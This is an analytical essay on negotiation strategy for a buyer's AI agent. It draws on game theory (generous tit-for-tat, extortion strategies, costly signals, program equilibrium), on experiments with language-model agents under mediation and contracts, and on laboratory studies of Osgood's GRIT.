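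The ceiling on g is the same for any population, because it depends only on what one counterpart can gain from one agent. Below it, no counterpart does better in the long run by exploiting the agent than by cooperating. The population does affect whether generosity raises the agent's own average score. Suppose that 1% of moves go wrong and every counterpart is either a strict tit-for-tat player or a permanent defector. In a very long game, an agent with g = 1/3 averages 2.92 points against a tit-for-tat player, compared with 2.25 for a strict agent. Against a defector it averages 0.69, compared with 1.02. Generosity therefore gives the higher average if at least about a third of counterparts are tit-for-tat players, and the share can be lower if the agent stops forgiving counterparts that never respond.

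A company that runs one agent in many negotiations has another reason to be cautious. *Crosstalk* occurs when behaviour in one relationship affects another, as when an agent treats one supplier according to what a different supplier just did. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* reports that the most generosity a group can show without rewarding a lone defector falls as crosstalk increases and as each player has more partners. This is probably because the defector sometimes benefits from someone else's good conduct. An agent that kept a separate record for each supplier could safely forgive more.

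## The case for holding firm

GRIT and tit-for-tat both open with a concession. Critics think this does damage that later toughness cannot repair. The concession may raise the supplier's hopes, suggest that the buyer is in trouble, or encourage other suppliers to make demands of their own. An agent could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### The supplier's hopes

Level-of-aspiration theory, which Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960, holds that bargainers with higher targets concede less, and that bargainers lower their targets when they meet a tough opponent. If the valve supplier would have settled for 45 days and a small price cut, getting the 45 days for nothing may lead it to hope for 30 days and no price cut. The theory works only while targets can still move. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* (MacMurray and Lawler, 1986)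 suggests that targets harden as talks go on, so toughness should have the most effect at the start.

In one experiment, 84 people negotiated to buy iron ore for an imaginary country by exchanging written offers over up to 17 rounds. The buyers thought the seller was another participant, but it was a program. The buyers started at $5 a ton and the program at $12. Over the first four rounds, a tough version of the program lowered its price by $1 in total and a soft version by $3. Some versions spread this reduction evenly, some made it all in the first two rounds, and some made none until the third. From round five, every version matched the buyer's concessions in full.

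| Buyers' average concession | Tough seller | Soft seller |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–4 | $1.11 | $1.76 |
| Whole negotiation | $2.99 | $2.48 |

Buyers conceded more in total to the tough seller, but the design accounts for much of the difference. After four rounds, the soft seller was asking $9 and its average buyer was offering $6.76. The tough seller was asking $11 and its average buyer was offering $6.11. Because the seller matched every later concession, a buyer who wanted a deal had to close half the remaining gap, which was about $1.12 with the soft seller and $2.45 with the tough one. Buyers would therefore have conceded roughly 70 cents more in total to the tough seller even if their hopes had never changed. The actual difference was 51 cents. The first four rounds are a cleaner test of the theory, and in those rounds buyers conceded more to the soft seller.

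The tough opening may still have been more profitable. By the same arithmetic, a deal with the tough seller would close at about $8.55 a ton and one with the soft seller at about $7.90. A high opening price earns the seller more if the buyer then splits the difference. The soft seller also got back only 59 cents for each dollar it conceded in the early rounds, while the tough seller got $1.11. This is more a reason to keep a first concession small, as Osgood advised, than to make none.

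The order of concessions mattered too. Sellers who gave early and then stopped drew $1.71 in the first four rounds, against $1.30 for the others, though the advantage had faded by the end. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (2021) reports seven studies of shrinking concessions, such as successive offers of $1,500, $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170, with 2,311 participants. People who received shrinking concessions made less ambitious counteroffers because they thought the other side was near its limit. This finding is awkward for GRIT, whose steps grow when the other side responds, because a supplier that sees a larger step after each of its own may reasonably expect more to come.

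Constant toughness also has drawbacks. MacMurray and Lawler cite earlier experiments in which bargainers who never softened got little in return or failed to reach a deal.

### What a concession gives away

The valve supplier doesn't know whether the buyer has another source or a production line about to stop. A buyer with time and alternatives can wait, so one that concedes first may well lack them. This argument assumes that buyers under pressure concede early more often than secure ones do, and that the supplier knows this and will hold out longer if it senses pressure. John Foster Dulles read friendlier Soviet behaviour as a sign of such pressure, and people who credit American pressure with later changes in Soviet policy make a similar case.

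Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a concession both narrows the gap and changes the opponent's estimate of one's firmness. If the agent calls 60 days its final position and then moves to 45, the supplier will doubt the next position the agent calls final. Schelling concluded that a bargainer who concedes needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the old position that the opponent finds convincing.

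Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, give the strictest form of the argument. Two sides divide a sum of money, and there is a small chance that either is obstinate, meaning it will insist on a fixed share forever. A flexible side has a reason to act obstinate, because once it reveals that it is flexible, the other side, which may still be obstinate, has no reason to yield. When the sides can make offers in quick succession, the one that reveals its flexibility accepts the other's whole demand almost at once. In this model, even a tiny concession loses everything in dispute. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that people did imitate the obstinate types.

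The same model shows what is lost when both sides hold firm. Suppose each demands 60% of $100,000, and the two are equally patient and equally likely to be obstinate. Neither gives in at the start. After that, each flexible side gives in at a random moment, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Two flexible sides can therefore expect only the $40,000 each would get by giving in immediately, and delay destroys the other $20,000. Abreu and Gul found that this waste disappears as obstinate types become very rare, provided each side can choose among many possible demands. The more patient side then gets the larger share.

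How much a concession reveals depends on who else makes such concessions. Suppose 30% of buyers are under pressure, and 60% of these offer a concession early, compared with 10% of secure buyers. A supplier that receives an early offer should raise its estimate that the buyer is under pressure from 30% to 72%. If the buyer has already shown the supplier a rival's quotation, which cuts the starting estimate to 5%, the same offer raises it only to 24%. If half of all secure buyers made early offers as a matter of policy, the estimate would rise only from 30% to 34%.

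A concession therefore does much less damage when the buyer is visibly strong, but the supplier must be able to verify that strength, since a desperate buyer can also claim to have alternatives. Osgood's safeguards also help, and announcing the policy in advance provides Schelling's excuse as well. Abreu and Gul's result also depends on the parties dividing a single sum and on obstinate types never giving up any of it. A buyer that pays 15 days sooner but refuses to move on price has revealed little about its flexibility on price.

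### What other suppliers learn

A firm that concedes to one supplier may have to concede to many. If sixteen suppliers with contracts like this one all got 45 days, it would cost the client $80,000 a year, the full value of the price cut the agent was seeking. At the 15% chance of success used earlier for a first step, the expected gain from that price cut is only $12,000, and giving two more suppliers the same terms would turn it into a loss.

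Schelling saw that the danger of setting a precedent can help a negotiator refuse a concession. A union that bargains with many employers can say that it would have to give the others whatever it gives this one, while an employer with a single plant has no other negotiations to point to. The argument also works with only one counterpart, because a concession today affects what that counterpart expects next year.

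But Schelling added that negotiators can stake their reputation only if others see both the opening position and the outcome. The payment terms in a valve contract are usually private. The reputation argument also assumes that other suppliers will learn only that the agent gives way. If the agent offers every supplier one small concession and nothing more until they reciprocate, they may learn that further concessions have to be earned. The client would then have to budget for a first concession to every supplier, and drop the policy if those concessions cost more than the responsive suppliers gave back.

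Software could make firmness easier to sustain. Schelling noted that a bargaining agent is hard to push if its instructions are difficult to change and the opponent knows it. A client could give its agent a price ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, and let the supplier verify this. The risk is that the supplier binds its own agent to a price floor above that ceiling. Schelling described two people who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, making a sale impossible. Clients may still want such agents. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that people voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own group's success.

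### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple rule can force an unfair split on the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. The extorting player remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on its outcome.

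Suppose the extorter wants to gain three times as much as its counterpart does, compared with deadlock. Deadlock is worth 1 point with the valve payoffs, so for each outcome the extorter calculates a balance: its own points minus 1, less three times the counterpart's points minus 1. It divides the balance by 26 and adds the result to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. (Any divisor of 13 or more would work.)

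| Last round | Points: extorter, counterpart | Balance | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the counterpart cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The balance divided by 26 is thus the expected change in the extorter's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The balance must then average zero as well, which means that

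extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (counterpart's average − 1),

whatever the counterpart does.

A counterpart that cooperates at random in half the rounds averages 1.52 points, while the extorter averages 2.56. If the counterpart cooperates every time, the averages rise to 1.91 and 3.73. A supplier in the counterpart's position that tries different approaches and keeps whichever raises its own score will probably end up cooperating fully, gaining 0.39 points a round while the extorter gains three times as much. Raising that multiple eventually leaves the counterpart little reason to cooperate, because its average for full cooperation falls towards the 1 point it gets in deadlock.

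The extorter never cooperates after a round in which both sides defected. It waits for the other side to break the deadlock, so an agent that makes the first conciliatory move gives the extorter the chance it needs to exploit that agent.

The scheme relies on a counterpart that cares only about its own score and takes the extorter's rule as fixed. Press and Dyson acknowledged that a counterpart who thinks the extorter might change can refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, until the extorter demands less. People often do refuse, and Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that extortion earned less than generosity as a result. However, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite.

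An agent can also remove the incentive for extortion without detecting it. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies fixed strategies, called "unbending", against which an extorter earns less the more unequal a share it demands, so its best choice is a fair split. Generous tit-for-tat has a similar effect when its forgiveness rate is at the one-third ceiling. Against it, the extorter in the example averages 2.62 points but would average 3 by always cooperating. Until the extorter changes strategy, however, the agent averages only 1.54.

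Two extorters with fixed rules end in permanent mutual defection, with 1 point each. Extorters that learn may do better. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. Networks that had practised against many different strategies learned to work out what an opponent was doing and adapt during the game. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and a new network trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. But when two of these extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. That took repeated training, which a buyer's agent won't get during a contract negotiation.

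### Where firmness is the right policy

Holding firm is most clearly right against a hardliner, because p in the break-even formula is then zero and every concession is a loss. If the supplier wants to end the contract, the extra cash may even help it while it looks for another customer. The agent should meanwhile look for another source of valves.

Firmness also makes sense against an opportunist when few rounds remain, or when delay hurts the opportunist more than the client. A supplier that must fill its order book by the end of the month will probably concede first if the agent waits. Having more power than the counterpart can also help. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players profited from extortion when they could replace other players.

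If nobody will ever change an extorter's rule, an agent that cares only about points should give in and take 1.91 a round, because refusing brings 1. Refusing makes sense if the supplier's managers review the results and might tell their software to demand less, or if giving in would lead others to treat the agent the same way.

Holding firm with a supplier that would reciprocate concessions wastes a potentially cooperative relationship. All types of supplier look the same in a deadlock, so the agent needs other evidence before it decides to hold firm. It has some evidence if the supplier has accepted several concessions without returning any, or rejects a change that would save it money and cost it nothing.

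## The case for costly signals and binding conditional offers

Advocates of firmness worry that a supplier will take a concession as a sign of desperation. The political scientist Kydd worked out when a costly signal can instead convince the supplier to trust the buyer, and developed the idea in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Other theorists would rather remove the need for trust by letting each side bind itself to cooperate only if the other does.

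### A concession too expensive to fake

Suppose the supplier faces one of two kinds of buyer. A sincere buyer will cooperate as long as the supplier does, and expects to gain 6 once it has the supplier's trust. An opportunist would exploit that trust for a gain of 4. The supplier cannot tell which kind it faces, so it waits for a concession.

| Cost of the concession | Sincere buyer's net gain | Opportunist's net gain | Who makes it |
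|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Both |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Only the sincere buyer |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

An opportunist would gain by making a concession that costs 2, so a supplier that thought one buyer in three was sincere should still think so after seeing that concession. A concession that costs 5 identifies a sincere buyer, because an opportunist would lose by making it. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which each type does what is best for it and the types act differently. Any cost between 4 and 6 would separate these two types, but a sincere buyer should pay only slightly more than 4, because paying more would gain it nothing.

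This works only because the sincere buyer has more to gain. If an opportunist could gain 8, perhaps by passing the supplier's designs to a cheaper manufacturer, it would make any concession that a sincere buyer would. The agent would then need a concession that hurts an opportunist more than it hurts a sincere buyer, such as a guaranteed minimum order for two years. A buyer that intends to stay loses only some flexibility, while one that plans to take the price cut and leave must pay for valves it doesn't want. Arms cuts can work the same way because, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, they hurt an expansionist state more than a state with no wish to expand.

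A convincing concession can also weaken the side that makes it. A buyer that has guaranteed its orders can no longer threaten to go elsewhere. Buzard and Horne (2024), in *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, argue that distrustful negotiators hold back useful concessions because they fear the other side will later use those concessions against them. The valve buyer could compromise by guaranteeing half its usual volume.

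### How high the first stakes should be

In Kydd's model, both sides are unsure about each other and both act at the same time. They play two rounds, and each player is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Yoder and Haynes explain the model with these second-round payoffs:

| Player's type and choice | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, cooperates | 2 | −1 |
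| Trustworthy, defects | 1 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy, cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy, defects | 2 | 0 |

The untrustworthy player has an opportunist's preferences. The trustworthy player would rather cooperate than cheat, and defects only if it expects the other side to. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which sets the stakes of the first round relative to the second. Each player believes the other is trustworthy with probability t.

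An untrustworthy player who pretends to be trustworthy in round one gives up α whatever the other side does. In return, it has a chance t of gaining 2 in round two from a player it has fooled. Pretending doesn't pay if

α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy player who cooperates in round one loses α if the other side is untrustworthy. If the other side is trustworthy, it gains α immediately and 2 in round two. Cooperating pays if

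t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α.

When t is one third, these conditions hold for any α between 2/3 and 2. Within that range, only trustworthy players cooperate in round one, and two players who both did so can cooperate safely in round two. Some untrustworthy players pretend to be trustworthy if the first-round stakes are lower, and trustworthy players are afraid to cooperate if the stakes are higher.

Kydd concluded that suitable first-round stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other, and that less trust calls for lower stakes. But the range of suitable stakes narrows quickly as trust falls. When t is 10%, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second, and when t is 1%, between 2% and 2.04%. An agent with only a rough idea of what the supplier stands to gain would probably choose stakes outside so narrow a range.

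Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player a type and told both players the chance that the other was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds). The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes, and the best second-round result paid $1.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, when they were about half of all players, and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in round two after middling first stakes, but they cooperated far less than the model predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one third, such pairs failed to cooperate in round two 60% to 80% of the time, even after middling stakes. An agent could therefore choose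 its concession well and still meet a supplier that trusts it too little.

### Can small steps add up?

GRIT's early steps are poor signals almost by design. Osgood wanted each to be safe for the side that takes it, so an opportunist can safely take it too. In the earlier example, the opportunist would give up 1 for a chance at 4.

Osgood's defenders can reply that the costs of a series of steps add up. Suppose the supplier withholds any trust worth exploiting until the buyer has taken five steps that cost 1 each. An opportunistic buyer that looks ahead will not begin, because it would spend 5 to gain 4. A sincere buyer can also limit its losses by stopping after one or two steps if the supplier seems hopeless. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) supports part of this reply with a model in which small initial gestures build enough trust for cooperation among several players.

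The series works as a signal only if the opportunist expects from the start to need all five steps. If it expects to need only three, it will begin, and after three it will give up another 2 to gain 4. The supplier's own concessions also reduce what the opportunist loses by faking. If the supplier returns half the value of each step, the opportunist loses only 2.5 over five steps, and the supplier would have to wait for nine before the total loss exceeded 4. GRIT is meant to produce this kind of reciprocation, so its success makes each step weaker evidence. Osgood's rule of taking larger steps after a response partly makes up for this.

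The agent has the same difficulty judging the supplier, since an opportunist may return small favours until the stakes rise. In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) studies a similar problem, in which someone must repeatedly decide whether to trust a partner who may prefer to treat her badly.

### When a large gesture makes sense

The agent could instead make one large concession. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff write in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* that George Downs and David Rocke, who used computer simulations to study arms races, identified three conditions that favour this. The opponent should be unlikely to be a hardliner, gestures should reach it with little noise, and the leader making them should take a long view.

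In an earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race in which one state made a conciliatory gesture of a chosen size. Its rival could keep building regardless, copy the first state's last change, or answer a gesture with a smaller one. They calculated how much better or worse off a gesture of each size left the first state, then compared seven strategies against different mixtures of the three kinds of rival.

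The sincere buyer's gain of 6 assumed that the supplier was certain to respond. If one supplier in five is a hardliner and one gesture in ten goes unnoticed, the chance of a response is 72%. The sincere buyer's expected gain is then about 4.3, so a concession costing 5 is no longer worth making. The opportunist's expected gain also falls, to about 2.9, so a concession costing 3 or 4 would separate the two types. But this works only if the supplier realizes that the agent was unsure of a response. Otherwise, a concession costing 3 will still look like something an opportunist would do.

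A short horizon is harder to overcome. The sincere buyer earns its 6 gradually, perhaps 1 a year for six years, while the opportunist takes its 4 at once. With only three years left on the contract, a sincere buyer would gain 3, so it could not profitably make a concession large enough to deter an opportunist.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control as sources of noise. A company has a control problem, for example, if its agent promises payment in 45 days but its accounts department keeps paying in 60.

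*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* also quotes a 1985 proposal by Garwin for the United States to temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of action, partly by piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. The United States would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and would make its own reduction permanent if the Soviet Union did so. The deadline limits the loss if the other side does nothing, though it also makes the gesture easier to fake.

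### Programs that read each other

Garwin's plan would still have left the United States with half its forces out of action for six weeks. A conditional commitment avoids such a gap if each side can check the other's commitment before either acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how computer programs could do this. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Both players can then submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

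With the valve payoffs, two such programs cooperate and earn 3 each. If the supplier submits any other program, the buyer's program defects and the supplier gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. The buyer never cooperates alone, because its program cooperates only with a copy of itself. The supplier doesn't have to be trustworthy, since even an opportunist prefers 3 to 1.

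Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, provided each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. Some of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose both sides submit programs that defect against any other program. When the two programs meet, the buyer always cooperates and the supplier cooperates only half the time. The buyer averages 1.5 and the supplier 4. Each would get at most 1 by submitting something else, so this is also an equilibrium. The two sides could therefore deadlock again over which program to submit.

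Requiring identical text is also fragile, since one extra space would make both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the text comparison with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds one. Two differently written programs can then cooperate, and neither can be exploited.

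A program could also simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and the process never ends. In 2019 Oesterheld solved this by having each program cooperate without simulating in a small share of cases, say 5%, and otherwise copy what its simulated opponent does. Eventually one simulated program cooperates without simulating, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on up the chain. A program that always defects can exploit the other only 5% of the time. Cooperation still starts with a small unilateral concession. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends this approach to many more outcomes, but shows that simulating programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

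### What binding agents would take

Program equilibrium requires policies that the other side can read. A language-model agent's policy consists of billions of weights plus its instructions, and nobody can yet prove from these how it will act in a negotiation. Simulation is more practical, but if a supplier handed over a copy of its agent, the buyer could try thousands of offers on the copy to find the lowest price it would accept. A neutral host could run both agents and disclose only whether they had agreed to cooperate.

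The players must also carry out what their programs choose. Tennenholtz imagined a shared computer that runs both programs, but noted that it may lack the authority to execute the moves they select. If the supplier's managers can overrule their agent afterwards, the buyer has learned only what the agent would have done. A contract with automatic payments or an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until both sides perform, would make the commitment more secure.

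Finally, the counterpart must be willing to bind itself, which a hardliner won't be. An opportunist should accept fair terms if its alternative is deadlock, but may refuse if it expects the agent to concede anyway.

### How language models used four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation rational for language-model agents. They used four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly:

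- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever made it and minus $2 for the other. If the claims match, each gets the amount claimed.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. They choose at the same time.
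- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that grows by half and pays everyone equally.

The researchers tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, and told each to maximize its own points. They ran every combination of models in every game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They tested the games both unchanged and with four kinds of mechanism.

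Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A longer version also covered that partner's earlier partners, and their partners in turn.

Under mediation, a player can let a third party choose its move according to a plan that everyone can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating player if only one does. Delegating to this mediator never earns less than defecting. The plan has the same conditional structure as Tennenholtz's program, but nobody has to read anyone's code.

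Contracts let players agree to transfer points depending on their moves. For example, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma might have to give a cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1 point, while cooperating with one would earn 2, and each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

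The table gives average scores across the four games. A score of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, longer record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
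| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Average after selection** | 0.02 | 0.99 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. It earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, and its cooperation mostly benefited the others. None of these players had a reason to reciprocate, because the game ended after one move.

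Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, though the reported uncertainty is large enough that mediation's lead over repetition may not be real. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues found that a single well-designed proposal was often sufficient for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did.

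A contract can still divide the gains badly. Gemini's scores above 1 came partly from other players' payments, which move points between players without creating any. Claude scored only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues judged that it was sometimes too nice. An agent that is good at reaching agreements may therefore still need its client to set a minimum share.

Reputation worked surprisingly poorly. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, and a longer record reduced cooperation further. A buyer should not count on other suppliers' agents to notice and reward its good conduct.

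The last row of the table comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. Cooperation almost disappeared without a mechanism, but became nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. Companies that keep replacing their agents with more profitable ones may therefore see more cooperation if binding agreements are available, and less if they aren't.

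Tewolde and colleagues also proved that mediation, contracts, enough repetition and the longer reputation record can each make full cooperation an equilibrium in these games, though universal defection remains one too. The experiment made agreement easier than it usually is, because proposals were free, the agents had to vote, and payments were enforced automatically.

### When someone still has to go first

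A real supplier can leave a proposal unread. If it suspects a trick, a carefully drafted conditional offer may only make it more suspicious. The agent could then make the offer easier to accept with a unilateral concession, such as paying the escrow fee or letting the supplier choose the mediator. It could also sign first and give the supplier 30 days to do the same. The client gives up little by signing first, because the terms take effect only if the supplier signs.

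A binding agreement is sometimes too expensive or impossible. Spending $8,000 on lawyers and verification to protect a $5,000 concession makes little sense. Governments often have no court that can enforce their promises to each other, and even companies struggle to write contracts for things that are hard to verify, such as whether a supplier will make an effort in an emergency. In those cases the agent has to rely on signals and repeated dealings.

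When the agent can make a binding offer, it can learn from the supplier's response. An opportunist may well accept fair terms, so acceptance doesn't show that a supplier is trustworthy. But if the agent has already addressed the supplier's doubts about enforcement and the supplier still refuses terms that would clearly benefit it, the supplier is either a hardliner or holding out for more.

Any opening concession should be small and end on a fixed date if the supplier doesn't sign. With the valve payoffs, the supplier earns 3 a round under a fair agreement, but 5 a round while the agent keeps cooperating without one.

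## Do people answer a unilateral concession in the laboratory?

Since about 1960, psychologists have tested how people respond to concessions by having them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for small sums. Players usually believed they were playing another person, but their partner was a program or an assistant following a script. Experimenters could therefore compare how much people cooperated with a partner who always conceded, one who matched their moves, and one who followed Osgood's rules.

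### Partners who never retaliate

In early experiments, unconditional cooperation worked poorly. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, describe a 1960 experiment in which Solomon compared a partner who always cooperated, one who copied the player's moves and one who always defected. People cooperated most with the copier and thought best of it, and they cooperated little with the other two. Keiffer and Deutsch cite several more experiments in which competitive or merely self-interested players exploited a partner who always cooperated, including Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*.

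Keiffer and Deutsch recruited 192 people in New York, aged 18 to 55, and told them to make as much money as they could. The players played one of six versions of the game against three programs: one that always cooperated, one that played tit-for-tat and one that always defected. They generally cooperated most with tit-for-tat. In five of the six versions, they exploited the always-cooperative program more than the others, meaning that they defected while expecting it to cooperate.

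The exception was a version that differed only in how it presented the payoffs. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966), a progress report to the US Navy on the same research, describes what the players saw. The table compares that version with one in which the always-cooperative program did especially poorly.

| | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|
| People kept cooperating | You gain 10, the other gets 0 | You gain 20, the other loses 30 |
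| People exploited the program | You lose 10, the other gains 20 | You get 0, the other loses 10 |

Both rows produce the same game when the two players' choices are added up. Each side gains 10 if both cooperate and loses 10 if both defect, and a lone defector gains 20 while a lone cooperator loses 20. But the upper row presents defecting as taking 30 from someone to gain 10, whereas the lower row presents cooperating as giving up 10 as a favor. People who saw the upper row tended to start by cooperating, and the program's steady cooperation then rewarded them for it. The valve buyer's agent might therefore do better to explain what the supplier's price costs its client than to ask for a favor in return.

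That suggestion is tentative, because only six players or groups faced each program in each version during the rounds that Keiffer and Deutsch analyzed. They had planned to use many more rounds, but only the first 30 were usable because the partner people met first affected how they treated later ones, even though the experimenters had said that each was a different person. A supplier may likewise treat the agent according to how the supplier's last customer behaved.

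### What one concession is worth in a deadlock

Deutsch's report also shows how often players cooperated after each possible result of the previous round, which gives a rough measure of what a single concession achieves.

| Previous round | Player cooperated next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 55% |
| Only this player cooperated | 29% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 29% |
| Both defected | 21% |

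After defecting, players cooperated in the next round 29% of the time if the other player had cooperated, and 21% of the time if the other had also defected. With the valve payoffs, conceding alone loses 1 point. An eight-percentage-point rise in the supplier's chance of cooperating is worth at most 0.32 points in the next round, so the concession would need a lasting effect to make up for that loss. The true effect may be smaller, since players who had just met a lone cooperator were probably in friendlier pairs to begin with.

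Players who expected the other player to cooperate did so themselves only 51% of the time. Convincing the supplier that the agent will cooperate is therefore not enough, because many people who are convinced will take advantage. The agent also has to make cooperation look better to the supplier than exploitation, and a single unexplained concession doesn't do that.

### Announced steps against silent matching

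Pilisuk and Skolnick published the first laboratory test of Osgood's proposal in 1968. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, then studied it in a long series of experiments. His version of GRIT was a program that stated its general intention, announced specific moves before making them, and retaliated to some extent if the player exploited it.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) compared GRIT with three other programs over 30 rounds. One competed and used its announcements to deceive, one silently played tit-for-tat, and one cooperated half the time. The players were 32 individuals and 32 groups, or eight of each per program if they were evenly divided. Both individuals and groups cooperated most with GRIT. Because the deceitful program also made announcements, GRIT's announcements did not work simply by making the partner seem more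 talkative.

In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time and announced nothing, and GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end. Players who had faced GRIT may have become less cooperative once the announcements and retaliation stopped, or players who had faced the other programs may have become more cooperative in response to the steady cooperation. In the first case, an agent would have to keep up the announcements and retaliation indefinitely, while in the second it could recover from a poor start just by cooperating consistently.

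A later experiment makes the second explanation less likely. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. For the first ten rounds, the program cooperated half the time with everyone. For the next ten, it followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or always cooperated. Players responded cooperatively only to GRIT, so ten rounds of unexplained cooperation were not enough to get them to cooperate.

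The competitors responded to GRIT as well as the cooperators did, although they thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful. This is some of the best evidence for Osgood's approach, because an agent in a deadlock cannot tell which kind of counterpart it has. But these competitors only leaned towards competing in a game, so they were probably closer to opportunists than to hardliners. They also cooperated somewhat less than the cooperators did in the last ten rounds.

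Tit-for-tat succeeded in the 1960s but failed in that experiment, most likely because Lindskold's program started copying players late and without explanation. After ten rounds of inconsistent behavior, players had only ten more to notice that the program was copying them. Solomon and Keiffer and Deutsch had compared copying with strategies that ignored the player completely, which are much easier to outperform.

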